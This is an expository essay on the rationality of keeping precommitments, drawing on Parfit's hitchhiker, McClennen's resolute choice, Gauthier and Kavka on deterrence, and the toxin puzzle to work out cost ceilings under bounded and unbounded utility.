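# Can the value of keeping a precommitment be unbounded?

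## Choosing now what to do later

A precommitment is a decision that tries to settle now what a person will do later, even if she would then prefer to do something else. People precommit when they make promises and threats, sign leases, or leave their bank card at home before a night out. Someone who can precommit often fares better than someone who cannot, because other people will deal with her and because she can carry out plans that she would otherwise be tempted to abandon. But she may later have to do something that by then brings her only loss. Philosophers discuss how large that loss may be using decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given one's beliefs and values.

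### Utility, bounds and money pumps

An agent who is unsure what will follow from her choice is choosing between prospects, that is, lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. On the orthodox theory she should prefer the prospect with the highest expected utility. To find it, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

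The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holiday as its example. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4), so only differences between outcomes are meaningful, and a loss is "large" only relative to other differences the agent cares about. Utility also need not be selfish. An agent who hates lying can count the lie as part of every outcome she reaches by lying.

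A utility function is bounded if the value of every outcome lies between two fixed levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes an early example of an upper bound from a 1728 letter by the mathematician Gabriel Cramér, who wrote that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible man than ten million, since ten million already satisfy every desire he could reasonably have. If a utility function is unbounded, then for any outcome there is a possible outcome that is better, or worse, by as much as you like. For example, utility would have no upper bound if each further day in Heaven added as much as the one before. Diminishing returns don't guarantee a bound. Cramér also considered valuing money by its square root, which grows more and more slowly but still eventually passes every limit. The lower bound matters most for how bad keeping a commitment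 can be, and an agent has no lower bound if each further day of pain is as bad for it as the last.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave her worse off than if she had refused them all. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at 5,000 dollars to an associate one at 5,500, the associate one to an assistant one at 6,000, and the assistant one to the full one. The dean charges her 20 dollars each time she swaps her contract for one she prefers. After three trades she holds the contract she started with and has lost 60 dollars. Philosophers use such stories to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

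### Parfit's hitchhiker

Much of the discussion of commitment concerns a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, where the only other driver is a stranger. He offers the stranger a great reward for driving him home, payable on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. Later writers usually set the reward at $1,000 and make the driver an expert at reading faces. In both versions, the driver gives a lift only to someone he correctly predicts will pay.

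A decision theorist would draw this as a tree with two choices for the traveller. He makes the first in the desert, where he settles on a plan and asks for the lift. Either the driver leaves without him, or he gets to town and makes the second choice, whether to hand over the money or keep it. So the tree has three ends: he stays in the desert, he is safe and 1,000 dollars poorer, or he is safe and has kept his money. Suppose that rescue is worth 100,000 dollars to him and that dollars are a fair measure of his utility. If staying in the desert is worth 0, the other two ends are worth 99,000 and 100,000. Nobody reaches the end worth 100,000, because a traveller who would keep the money never gets to town.

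A naive chooser picks the plan with the best prospect and sets out on it, without asking whether he will carry it through. If he forgets about the driver's skill, he plans to ride and not pay. If he remembers it, he plans to pay, perhaps quite sincerely, because that is the best plan that will get him a lift. In town he would look at his options afresh and find that 1,000 dollars are better kept. The driver foresees this and leaves, and the naive traveller ends with 0, probably puzzled. (Gustafsson keeps the naive chooser apart from the myopic one, who treats each choice as if it were the only one he would ever make; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the two words for one approach.)

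The sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, starting from the end of the decision tree and working back. He sees that once in town he would keep the money, so he rules out the plan of riding and then paying because he can't count on himself to complete it. A driver who foresees this will not take him, so he too ends with 0, as he could have explained in advance.

In other cases this foresight is valuable. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and sail home, but he expects their song to change his preferences. A naive Ulysses would sail there unrestrained and stay on the island forever. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and reaches Ithaca with some loss of dignity. The traveller in the desert has no way to bind himself, and his preferences don't change. He ranks the three outcomes in the same order throughout, but fewer of them remain open to him as he goes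 on.

A resolute chooser decides in the desert to pay the driver once in town, and he does, although he could walk away and keep the 1,000 dollars. The driver foresees the payment and takes him to town, so the chooser ends with 99,000 dollars. The philosopher Edward McClennen is a notable defender of this policy.

Parfit argued that the other two could not simply decide to do the same. A man who knows that he never acts against his own interest also knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The traveller must already be the kind of person who pays. Parfit agreed that it would be better for him to be that kind of person, but did not infer that paying is rational. On the Self-interest Theory, the view Parfit was examining, a person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. He should therefore make himself disposed to keep such promises if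 he can, yet he acts irrationally each time he keeps one at a loss. Parfit saw no contradiction in this. Most of the later disagreement is about whether an act can be irrational when it comes from a disposition worth having.

Another doubt is whether resolute choice is coherent. If the traveller cares about keeping his word, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts that as a feature of the outcomes. If his honesty is worth more than 1,000 dollars to him, he prefers to pay, and a sophisticated chooser with the same values also gets the lift. An agent is resolute in the strict sense only if he keeps the commitment when breaking it still comes out ahead after everything of that sort has been counted. He is then choosing against his preferences, all things considered, which the entry says seems to defy the very notion of preference. The entry goes on to assume that rational agents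 are sophisticated.

The objection has force, but the sophisticated agent keeps ending up with less than she could have had, in everyday cases as well as in the desert. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who wants to watch one episode of a television show in her coffee break. She ranks one episode above none, and none above two. After the first episode, she will temporarily rank two above one, and one above none. She foresees that if she watches one, she will watch a second, so she watches none, even though she prefers one episode to none at every moment.

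Money pumps can exploit her in the same way. Looking ahead defeats the dean's original scheme, because a candidate who knows all three offers in advance will stop trading before she gets back to the post she started with. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The candidate holds the full professorship, and the series ends as soon as she accepts anything. The dean first offers to let her keep that post for a small fee, then offers the associate post, then the assistant one. She knows that at the third offer she would take the assistant post, which she prefers to her own. At the second she would therefore take the associate post, to avoid ending up as an assistant. Her choice at the first offer is then between paying the fee and becoming an associate professor, so she pays to keep a post she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. If her preferences would stay the same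 when the same small sum was added to every option, a longer series of this kind would cost her more than a million dollars.

A resolute candidate could plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan. Gustafsson does not accept this solution. He thinks that paying at the first offer is the reasonable thing to do, given her preferences, and that the problem is that those preferences are cyclical. This diagnosis doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, whose preferences contain no cycle.

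### Binding, penalties and resolve

Resolve is only one way to make a commitment hold. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) gives a modern version of the Ulysses story. Ulysses wants to go home from the office to dinner with Penelope, but he will pass a bar called the Sirens, and he expects that when his friends call out to him he will prefer to join them. He could bind himself by taking another road. Verbeek, following the political theorist Jon Elster, describes binding as acting now to remove some of the options the agent would otherwise have later. The binding must also be easier and demand less of her than doing the right thing unbound. The classic example is Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. A hitchhiker in the desert could bind himself by giving his bank an irrevocable order to make a transfer when he arrives.

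A penalty leaves the options in place but changes their payoffs. Suppose the traveller signs a contract under which he owes 5,000 dollars if he fails to pay the 1,000. In town, paying costs him 1,000 dollars and not paying costs him 5,000, so he pays without needing any strength of character. If a court would enforce the contract only with probability p, the expected cost of default is 5,000p dollars, and the arrangement works only if p is greater than 1/5. Even if enforcement is certain, a penalty keeps him only to prices below it, so he would default on any price above 5,000 dollars.

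In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou classes both methods as precommitment devices, which either prevent an agent from abandoning a course of action or heavily penalise doing so. Such devices may be hard to find and can be expensive. The sophisticated hitchhiker would pay up to 99,000 dollars for one to get the lift that a resolute traveller gets without it. Andreou observes that if rational agents can be resolute, paying to remove or penalise an option may be needlessly roundabout, and useful only to people whose resolve is weaker than it should be.

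An agent who relies on resolve alone can still break the commitment later, and the consequences of each option are unchanged. Only in this case is there a question whether *keeping* the commitment is rational. One can ask whether Ulysses was wise to have himself tied up, but not whether he is rational to sail on once tied, because he then decides nothing. The traveller who faces a penalty for breaking his commitment does decide, but an ordinary comparison of consequences settles the matter. The resolute traveller stands in town with both options open, and the ordinary comparison favours breaking his commitment. Andreou states the resulting puzzle for commitment in general, which looks redundant if the agent prefers the option she committed to and irrational if she does not.

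One proposed solution, which Verbeek attributes to the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, is that a genuine decision to go home makes it infeasible for Ulysses to enter the bar, so a later wish for a beer has no effect. Verbeek objects that deciding would then cure every weakness of will, and that nobody could blame Ulysses for going back on a genuine decision, since no one ever would. The view also explains why Ulysses cannot enter the bar, when it needs to explain why he should not. This seems right, so a defender of resolve has to find a reason for the later act that still has weight while the alternative is available.

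How much weight the commitment deserves is a further question, and a payment of 1,000 dollars is only a mild test of it. Paying is part of the traveller's best plan ex ante, when he makes the commitment, but it is a plain loss ex post, when he has to keep it. Both remain true if the driver asks for 50,000 dollars, or even 99,000. Above 100,000 dollars the traveller would have done better to stay where he was, so in this case his baseline, meaning how well he would have done with no commitment, suggests a limit. But a commitment that will probably never fall due can be well worth making even if keeping it would lose far more than making it gained, and if the agent's utility has no lower bound, there is no limit to how large that loss could be.

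Unbounded utility may also create a need for commitments. According to the forum post *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, an agent who maximises an unbounded utility function can be in the hitchhiker's position, wanting to adopt a rule beforehand and to break it once some event has happened. Its author does not think this is decisive against unbounded utility, since there are other reasons to want to be able to precommit, but calls precommitments "messy, risky and ad hoc" and would prefer a bounded function.

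Anyone who defends resolve therefore has to say how much the agent should be willing to lose, when the time comes, to keep her commitment. A view's loss limit is the largest such loss she should accept according to that view, if there is one.

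## What "unbounded" can mean, and how the cost ceiling is calculated

The claim that the value of keeping a commitment is unbounded can mean any of three things: that an agent can gain without limit from being able to commit herself (unlimited gain); that no loss is too large to accept in order to keep a commitment, so there is no cost ceiling (unlimited cost); or that keeping the commitment comes before every other consideration (absolute priority). None of these follows from either of the others, though it is easy to argue for one and then conclude another.

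Parfit's hitchhiker can have an unlimited gain and a cost ceiling of zero. Suppose the driver still wants 1,000 dollars, but the rescue is worth a million to the traveller, or a billion. His gain from being someone who pays grows with the value of the rescue, and it can grow without limit if his utility has no upper bound. On the Self-interest Theory, it would still be irrational for him to pay even one dollar once he is in town.

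The loss worth risking to keep a commitment can also be unlimited when the possible gain is limited. Imagine a woman whose life is so good that nothing could improve it by more than 10 units of utility, although it could get worse without limit. A gain of 10 can justify risking any given loss if its probability is low enough, as the calculation below shows. She still does not give her commitments absolute priority, because she would consider some loss too large for each of them.

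A man who gives his word absolute priority may gain nothing by it, perhaps because nobody who deals with him believes he does. The costs he would accept may also be limited. If the worst possible outcome is only one unit of utility below the best, he will accept any possible cost, but none can exceed one unit. Philosophers often stop short of a priority this strict. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka (1987) names Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel, Richard Brandt and Michael Walzer as writers who treat some moral rules as absolute but concede that exceptions might be necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

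"Unlimited cost" can have a weaker or a stronger meaning. The weaker is that for every cost, however large, some commitment is worth making at that cost. The stronger is that a single commitment is worth making at every cost. The weaker claim allows each commitment to have its own finite ceiling, just as a bank may give every customer a credit limit without setting a maximum for those limits.

### Costs that arise only if something goes wrong

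Some commitments leave the agent no worse off unless they fail. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives the example of two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. The farmer nearer the public road needs the shared stretch, so her neighbour plans to stop helping and leave the work to her. She threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. If the threat works, he goes on helping and she never has to carry it out. If it fails, she must either back down or neglect a lane that she needs. Kavka makes the same point about deterrence in general, where an intention that works prevents the situation in which the agent would have to act on it.

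Other commitments have the same structure. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan for a fee keeps the fee and pays only if the friend defaults.

Call the occasion on which the agent would have to bear the cost the test, and let q be the chance that it comes. If it does not come, she ends up better off than her baseline by G. If it comes and she keeps the commitment, she ends up worse off than her baseline by C. (For the farmer, the baseline is maintaining the lane alone.) Setting the baseline at 0, the expected utility of making the commitment is

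EU = (1 − q)G − qC

Making it pays when (1 − q)G is greater than qC, which is the same as

C < G(1 − q)/q

The right-hand side is the ex ante cost ceiling, which equals the gain multiplied by (1 − q)/q, the odds against the test. For a gain of 10, the ceiling is as follows.

| Chance of the test (q) | Odds against it | Cost ceiling if G = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 to 9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 10 |
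| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 990 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 to 1 | 9,999,990 |

Gauthier describes the same comparison in words. He points out that a threat that will probably fail can still be worth making if failure would do little harm, as in the top row. He also accepts that if the chance of failure is small enough, even an apocalyptic threat, one that would be disastrous for the threatener if it failed, could look in advance like her best option.

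The formula also implies that a cost of C is worth risking when q, the chance of the test, is less than G/(G + C), which is above zero however large C is. With a gain of 10, a cost of a billion is worth risking if the chance of the test is below about one in a hundred million. An agent who maximises expected utility therefore accepts unlimited cost in the weaker sense, although each commitment still has a finite ceiling. This requires that her utility has no lower bound and that she can find commitments with a low enough chance of being tested.

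### Costs that arise whenever the commitment works

Someone who makes a promise, by contrast, usually has to bear its cost because the promise has worked. In another of Gauthier's farming stories, adapted from David Hume, one farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, but he will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. If her promise convinces him, she has to keep it after she already has what she wanted.

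Let s be the chance that the neighbour accepts, G what his help is worth to her, and c what it costs her to return it. If he refuses, she is at her baseline. The promise is then worth s(G − c) to her, which is positive for any s above zero as long as c is less than G. This condition doesn't depend on s because she bears the cost only when she receives the gain. The cost ceiling is therefore the gain itself, as it was for the hitchhiker, so the cost worth bearing for a promise of this kind can rise without limit only if the gain does.

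Some promises also carry a risk of turning out badly. In a further version of the harvest, Gauthier puts the first farmer's life at 5 if the two don't cooperate. If they help each other, it goes at 8 with probability 0.8 and at 0 with probability 0.2, depending on luck. The expected value of promising and keeping the promise is

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

which is better than 5. Here G is 3, C is 5 and q is 0.2, so the ceiling is 12, and the promise would still be worth making if the bad outcome were −6 instead of 0.

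She would prefer to promise her help only if her luck is good. But her neighbour would turn down that conditional promise, because it gives him a 0.8 chance of 10 and a 0.2 chance of 0, an expected value of 8, and he gets 9 on his own. An unconditional promise gives him 10, so he accepts. She can get the gain only by promising to help in the bad case too, so she has to decide in advance whether to make a promise that may leave her worse off than making none.

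### How much depends on the chance of a test

Philosophers have discussed such calculations mostly in connection with nuclear deterrence. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so C includes deaths in other countries as well. Kavka stipulates that the intention would very likely deter the attack, and that the probabilities and harms strongly favour having it. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, likewise assumes that the threat carries only a minimal risk of use, and admits that this is a "huge and controversial assumption" about real-world deterrence.

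The assumption matters because the ceiling is almost inversely proportional to q when q is small. For example, an agent with a gain of 10 might be 99 per cent sure that the chance of a test is one in a million, but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a hundred. Her overall chance of facing the test is then about one in ten thousand, which lowers her ceiling from 10 million to about 99,000. Few people could claim to be more than 99 per cent sure of their estimate of the chance of a war or of a friend's ruin.

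She also can't assume that q will stay the same if she makes the threat more extreme. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats are normally somewhat implausible because carrying them out would be costly or irrational, so the threatener has to find a way to make them plausible enough. A more ruinous threat frightens people more if they believe it, but they also have more reason to doubt it. If the doubt outweighs the fear, raising C increases q and lowers the ceiling.

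Sometimes nobody can give a reliable figure for q. In such cases, Kavka still counts a great deal of utility as at stake if some of the possible outcomes differ enormously in value. That may be a good reason to take the choice seriously, but the formula gives no ceiling without at least a rough range for q.

### Bounded utility and extreme acts

A bounded utility function puts a limit on C. One might expect it to rule out the most extreme commitments too, but it doesn't.

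The essay *On expected utility, part 2* gives an example on a scale from 0 to 1. A woman would like to go for a walk, but deer may trample her garden while she is out. A walk with the garden intact has a utility of 1, staying at home to guard it has 0.9, and a walk that ends with the garden ruined has 0. She should go if the chance of deer trampling the garden is below 10 per cent. In the formula, her possible gain is 0.1 and her possible loss is 0.9, which would take her to the bottom of the scale. If the end of the world also had a utility of 0, putting it in place of the ruined garden would not change the calculation.

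The same holds for commitments. On a scale from 0 to 1, C cannot be greater than 1. If G is 0.01 and C is 1, making the commitment is worthwhile when q is below 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, so below that chance even the worst possible act is acceptable ex ante. (The exact threshold is 0.01, because an agent who can still gain 0.01 is at most 0.99 above the bottom of the scale, which limits C to 0.99.) At higher chances, the ceiling rules out some acts. If q is 0.05, for example, the ceiling on C is 0.19.

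A bounded utility function is in one way more permissive than an unbounded one. Suppose an agent's commitment would, if tested, require her to cause a number of deaths. On her bounded scale, a thousand deaths lower utility by 0.495, a million by about 0.989, and no number by as much as 0.99. If the chance of a test is 0.009 and she gains 0.01 when there is no test, her expected gain is 0.991 × 0.01, or about 0.0099. Her expected loss is always below 0.009 × 0.99, or about 0.0089, so she should accept the commitment however many deaths it might require. If each death instead lowered utility by the same amount, some number of deaths would be too many at any chance of a test above zero.

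A defender of bounded utility can reply that ordinary gains should take up only a tiny part of the scale. If the gain were a billionth of the scale's full range, committing to the worst act would be acceptable only if the chance of having to do it were below about one in a billion, and few real commitments carry so little risk. This seems a reasonable way to set the scale, but it rules out most such commitments because the gain is so small relative to the worst loss, and the bound alone would not rule out any of them.

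### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

Another way to avoid extreme gambles is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. *On expected utility, part 2* explains that an agent who maximises an unbounded utility function will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a better one, if the better one is good enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and an agent who ignores tiny chances avoids it. But when a commitment will probably never fall due, the unlikely outcome is a loss, and an agent who ignores it is reckless.

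Suppose someone ignores every chance below one in a million. Once q is below that level, she drops qC from the calculation and asks only whether G is greater than zero. She should then make the commitment for any gain, whatever it would cost her to keep. With a gain of 10 and a q of one in two million, an agent who maximises expected utility would refuse at any cost above about 20 million. For the agent who ignores the chance, cost is unlimited in the stronger sense, since a single commitment is worth making at every cost.

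Small risks also add up. If she makes a million commitments, each with an independent one in two million chance of falling due, she treats every one as safe, but the chance that at least one will fall due is about 39 per cent.

*On expected utility, part 2* offers an argument that small probabilities need no special treatment, because each is made up of larger ones. Someone might be indifferent between saving one life for certain and an even chance of saving two, between saving two for certain and an even chance of saving four, and so on. Seven such steps, each involving only a coin toss, take her from saving one life for certain to a chance of about 0.8 per cent of saving 128.

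The same construction causes trouble for an agent who ignores chances below one in a million. Suppose her commitment falls due only if a coin lands heads twenty times in a row, a chance of one in 1,048,576. She ignores that chance and commits herself. After the first head, the chance is one in 524,288, which she does count, and with a gain of 10 her ceiling is now about 5.2 million. If keeping the commitment would cost more than that, she will now want to get out of it, although before the toss she would have accepted any cost. She knew from the start that the first toss might come up heads and what she would then think, so she has learned nothing that she couldn't have planned for.

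Something similar can happen to a moral absolutist, who believes that certain acts are always wrong. Kavka limits his argument to cases with at most a small risk of performing such an act, partly to make the argument acceptable to some absolutists. An absolutist who is satisfied with that restriction could approve of committing oneself to an act that he thinks nobody may ever perform, as long as the occasion for it is unlikely to arise.

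### When the improbable case has come

These calculations apply when the agent makes her commitment. When the test comes, its probability is 1 rather than one in a hundred or one in a million, and putting q = 1 into the formula gives a ceiling of zero. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes this change for nuclear deterrence. Before an attack, a policy of retaliation may lead to either deterrence or retaliation, but after an attack, deterrence is no longer possible and keeping to the policy makes the further harm certain.

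Gauthier's early view, as MacIntosh reports it, was that the agent allowed for this possibility when she chose the policy, so recalculating now would count it twice. MacIntosh rejects this because the conditions that made the policy best no longer hold. The original calculation included the bad case, correctly weighted at qC, and showed that the commitment was worth making. The dispute is over whether that gives her a reason to keep it now.

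MacIntosh separates several questions: whether it is rational to form an intention that one would have no reason to act on, whether it is rational to act on that intention if one has somehow formed it, and, if the two answers must match, which determines the other. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), describes the puzzle as a paradox in which it seems right to form the conditional intention to retaliate but wrong to fulfil it. He notes that the philosopher Anthony Kenny escapes the paradox by holding that forming the intention is wrong, and Gauthier by holding that fulfilling it is right.

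Kroon and Kavka both accept that making the threat can be rational even though carrying it out is not. Kavka argues that a fully rational and moral agent could not form the intention to carry it out, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Kroon argues that she could form it. If Kavka is right, a commitment may have a favourable ex ante sum even though such an agent cannot make it.

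Suppose an agent made a commitment with a gain of 10, a one-in-a-million chance of a test and a cost ceiling of nearly 10 million. The test has come, and keeping her word will cost her 9 million. She calculated correctly and would make the same commitment again in the same circumstances. But keeping her word can no longer get her the gain of 10, and she still needs a reason to keep it.

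## Resolute choice: reasons to keep a plan one would now reject

Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and in later papers that an agent who sticks to a good plan can do better than a sophisticated agent, judged by her preferences both when she makes the plan and when she must carry it out. If this advantage is why resolve is rational, then resolve is rational only as long as keeping the plan sacrifices less than the agent gains from it.

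### Irene's diet

Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates McClennen's account with a woman called Irene, who wants to diet but knows she will give up when the time comes. She can have her dentist wire her jaw shut now, or leave it alone and decide later whether to keep to the diet or abandon it. Piper gives each outcome a value for Irene at each time.

| | Keep to the diet | Have her jaw wired | Abandon the diet |
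|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when planning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when dieting | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A naive Irene plans to diet, leaves her jaw alone and then gives up, which is the worst outcome by her earlier ranking. A sophisticated Irene foresees this, rules out the diet as unachievable, and goes to the dentist. A resolute Irene leaves her jaw alone and keeps to the diet, although by then she would rather abandon it.

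In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek distinguishes these choosers by three conditions that McClennen thought plausible for any rational plan. Dynamic consistency requires a plan that the chooser accepts at the start to remain acceptable to her partway through. Normal and extensive form coincidence requires her to aim for the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or in several. Separability means that the rest of a plan is acceptable only if she would adopt it as a new plan from where she now stands.

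McClennen proved that an agent can meet all three only if her preferences satisfy the orthodox theory, which requires them to be stable. Irene's preferences shift, so she must give up one condition. The naive Irene gives up dynamic consistency, since she adopts a plan that she will later find unacceptable. The sophisticated Irene gives up coincidence, because she would have picked the diet if a single choice could have settled it. The resolute Irene gives up separability. At dinner, she takes the option that continues her plan, regardless of what she would choose if she were starting afresh.

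The earlier Irene's wish to keep the plan is a poor argument for keeping it, since the later Irene wants something else. McClennen therefore defends resolve only in some cases. Verbeek reports that McClennen counts an outcome as best only if the agent's earlier and later selves can agree that it is. The diet passes this test when compared with the dentist, because it is worth 5 instead of 4 to the earlier Irene and 3 instead of 1 to the later one. The later Irene would most like to abandon the diet, but if she had been going to do that, she would have had her jaw wired instead. According to Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the defence also rests on the scarce resources that planning saves, which the agent values at both times. Here they would include the dentist's fee.

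### How much the later self can bear

Piper's numbers show the point at which McClennen's defence no longer applies. Judged ex post, Irene loses 5 − 3 = 2 by keeping to the diet instead of dropping it. If the diet became harder and its value to her fell from 3 to 2, she would lose 3 but still be better off than with a wired jaw. At a value of 1, she would lose 4 and be no better off than with a wired jaw. So if dropping the plan is worth d to the later self, and the result of sophisticated choice is worth s to her, the ceiling on the loss is d − s. For Parfit's hitchhiker, d is 100,000 dollars and s is 0, so the ceiling is the whole value of the rescue.

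The ceiling therefore depends on what else the agent could have done. If the dentist had a gentler device, which the later Irene would value at 2.5, the ceiling would fall from 4 to 2.5. The traveller in the desert has the highest possible ceiling because he has no other way out.

It also matters whether the later self has shared in the gain. The agent at the end of the last section accepted a one-in-a-million risk for a gain of 10, and she will now lose 9 million by keeping her word. If she had chosen as a sophisticated agent and never made the commitment, she would be at the baseline, 9 million better off than if she keeps it. McClennen's condition therefore fails, and it would fail even if the loss were only 9. A defender of resolve could apply the condition to her prospects before the test came, when the commitment was still a good bet. But then the person who agrees to the plan would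 no longer be in the position of the one who has to bear the loss.

McClennen's account thus supports promises and self-control much better than threats that have failed. It allows unlimited losses only in the weaker sense, since a commitment with a finite gain can justify only a finite loss. Sticking with a St Petersburg prospect, whose expected value is infinite, is a harder case. Piper thinks resolute choice is justified even when neither shared advantage nor saved resources support it, which would remove this limit. McClennen resisted separating resolve from its practical benefits.

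### The toxin puzzle

In Irene's case, keeping to the plan at least gives her the diet. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which carrying out the plan achieves nothing. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but has no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You may then change your mind and not drink the toxin.

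The contract forbids obvious tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, signing away your assets to a political party you dislike, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. There is also no evidence that earlier winners drank more often than losers. You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but drinking doesn't get you the million.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in steps:

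1. Whether you have the money by tomorrow morning doesn't depend on what you do tomorrow afternoon.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
4. You can see all this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do what she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So you cannot form the intention, and you will not get the money.

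Kavka supports the fifth step with the view that intentions are dispositions to act, based on the agent's reasons for the act. If they were commands that people gave themselves, you could issue one at midnight and collect the million. The million gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. Kavka thinks that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as their evidence limits what they can believe.

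David Gauthier accepts the fifth step but thinks you can form the intention, so he needs a reason for you to drink. As Levy explains, he rejects the move from the first step to the second, because the money already being in the bank shows only that drinking will bring no further benefit. You may still have a backward-looking reason to drink, namely that you rationally formed this intention and everything has turned out as you expected. Gauthier compares whole courses of action, and the better one includes drinking. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is better than doing neither and staying as you were.

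You would do even better to intend to drink, collect the money and then change your mind. Gauthier replies that if you have this in mind at midnight, you do not really intend to drink. You might change your mind later, but you cannot plan to, so he does not count this as a course of action.

Levy agrees that the intention is rational, in the sense that having it would be beneficial, but denies that drinking is. He objects that Gauthier uses two standards. Gauthier judges a course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the rival course. By the same method, he should compare the outcome of drinking with that of not drinking, and drinking has the worse outcome. Gauthier could reply that each step in a rational course is rational because the course is, but Levy finds no argument for this. People who stick to the best courses may well do better over their lives, but some of the steps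 they take could still be irrational. Levy concludes, much as Parfit did about the hitchhiker, that a course worth following can include an act that isn't worth doing. Levy does not claim to have shown that anyone can form the intention.

The disagreement depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Levy presumes that acts and courses of action should be compared in the same way unless someone shows otherwise, and Gauthier denies that single acts are the right things to compare. But Gauthier wants to show that drinking is rational, so it is fair to ask him for the argument.

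Michael Bratman, whom Levy counts as sympathetic to Kavka's reasoning, treats temptation and the toxin differently. He asks how the agent would feel about her choice once the plan was over. If Irene keeps to her diet, she will probably be glad, and if she gives up she will regret it, so she can rationally hold out even while she would prefer to eat. Someone who does not drink the toxin ends up rich and healthy, with nothing to regret. This test fits most people's judgement of the two cases, but it gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay unless he cares about honesty or about the driver, because otherwise he will not regret keeping his 1,000 dollars.

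### Making the toxin worse

Suppose that a million dollars is worth as much to you as avoiding 100 days of this illness. Gauthier and McClennen would have you drink the toxin if it made you ill for one day, or even for 99, although you already have the money and could stay well by not drinking. They would not have you drink it if it made you ill for 101 days, because you would have done better to refuse the offer. Gauthier's test is whether carrying out the plan leaves you better off than never having made it.

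On Kavka's view, you cannot form the intention to drink the toxin whether it would make you ill for one day or for 99, so the ceiling is close to zero. It may be slightly above zero, because he claims only that you cannot intend to drink when you have a *substantial* reason not to, and a moment's mild nausea might not be one. Bratman's ceiling for the toxin is zero, since you would never regret not drinking it. His ceiling is higher in cases of temptation, at the point where the agent would no longer be glad to have held out.

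Levy holds that drinking is irrational however short the illness, but that the intention to drink can be worth having even if the illness would last more than 100 days, provided you might not carry it out. If you had only an even chance of drinking, the expected length of the illness would be halved, and the intention would be worth having for an illness of up to 200 days.

These answers leave out the value that some people place on steadfastness itself. Kavka sets such people aside, but *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* cites an argument by Sobel that this value can make the intention to drink rational. Someone who would accept up to three days of illness, but no more, to avoid going back on her word has an ordinary reason to drink, and the value she places on keeping her word is bounded.

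If the prize were a billion dollars, the ceiling would be higher on Gauthier's and McClennen's views, and as the prize grew it could rise without limit if utility has no upper bound. The ceiling would stay the same on Kavka's, Bratman's and Levy's views, because a larger prize gives you no more reason to drink the toxin once you have the money.

### Does doing better prove that resolve is rational?

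McClennen and Gauthier both argue that resolve is rational because resolute agents end up with more. Verbeek thinks that this success can't prove that resolve is rational. He draws on David Velleman, who holds that we have to discover which procedure of choice is correct, as we discover whether a belief is true, and can't settle the question by choosing whichever procedure has the best results. In the toxin case, resolute people do better because the billionaire rewards them for being resolute. Inferring from this that drinking is rational is like inferring that a belief is well supported because it is useful to hold, as believing everything the party claimed might have been in Stalin's Russia.

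A defender of resolve can answer that success is the only standard a procedure of choice must meet. Verbeek admits that accusing this defender of begging the question will convince only those who already deny this. He sides with Velleman because he thinks rational action relates to success much as rational belief relates to truth, so a rational person can fail and an irrational one can succeed. He thinks success still matters somewhat, since nobody should follow a procedure that she believes will fail.

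In some cases there is also no best outcome by which to measure success. Verbeek describes an agent who chooses among three lotteries with no idea how likely the events are. She wants to minimise her largest possible regret, which is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got given the same event.

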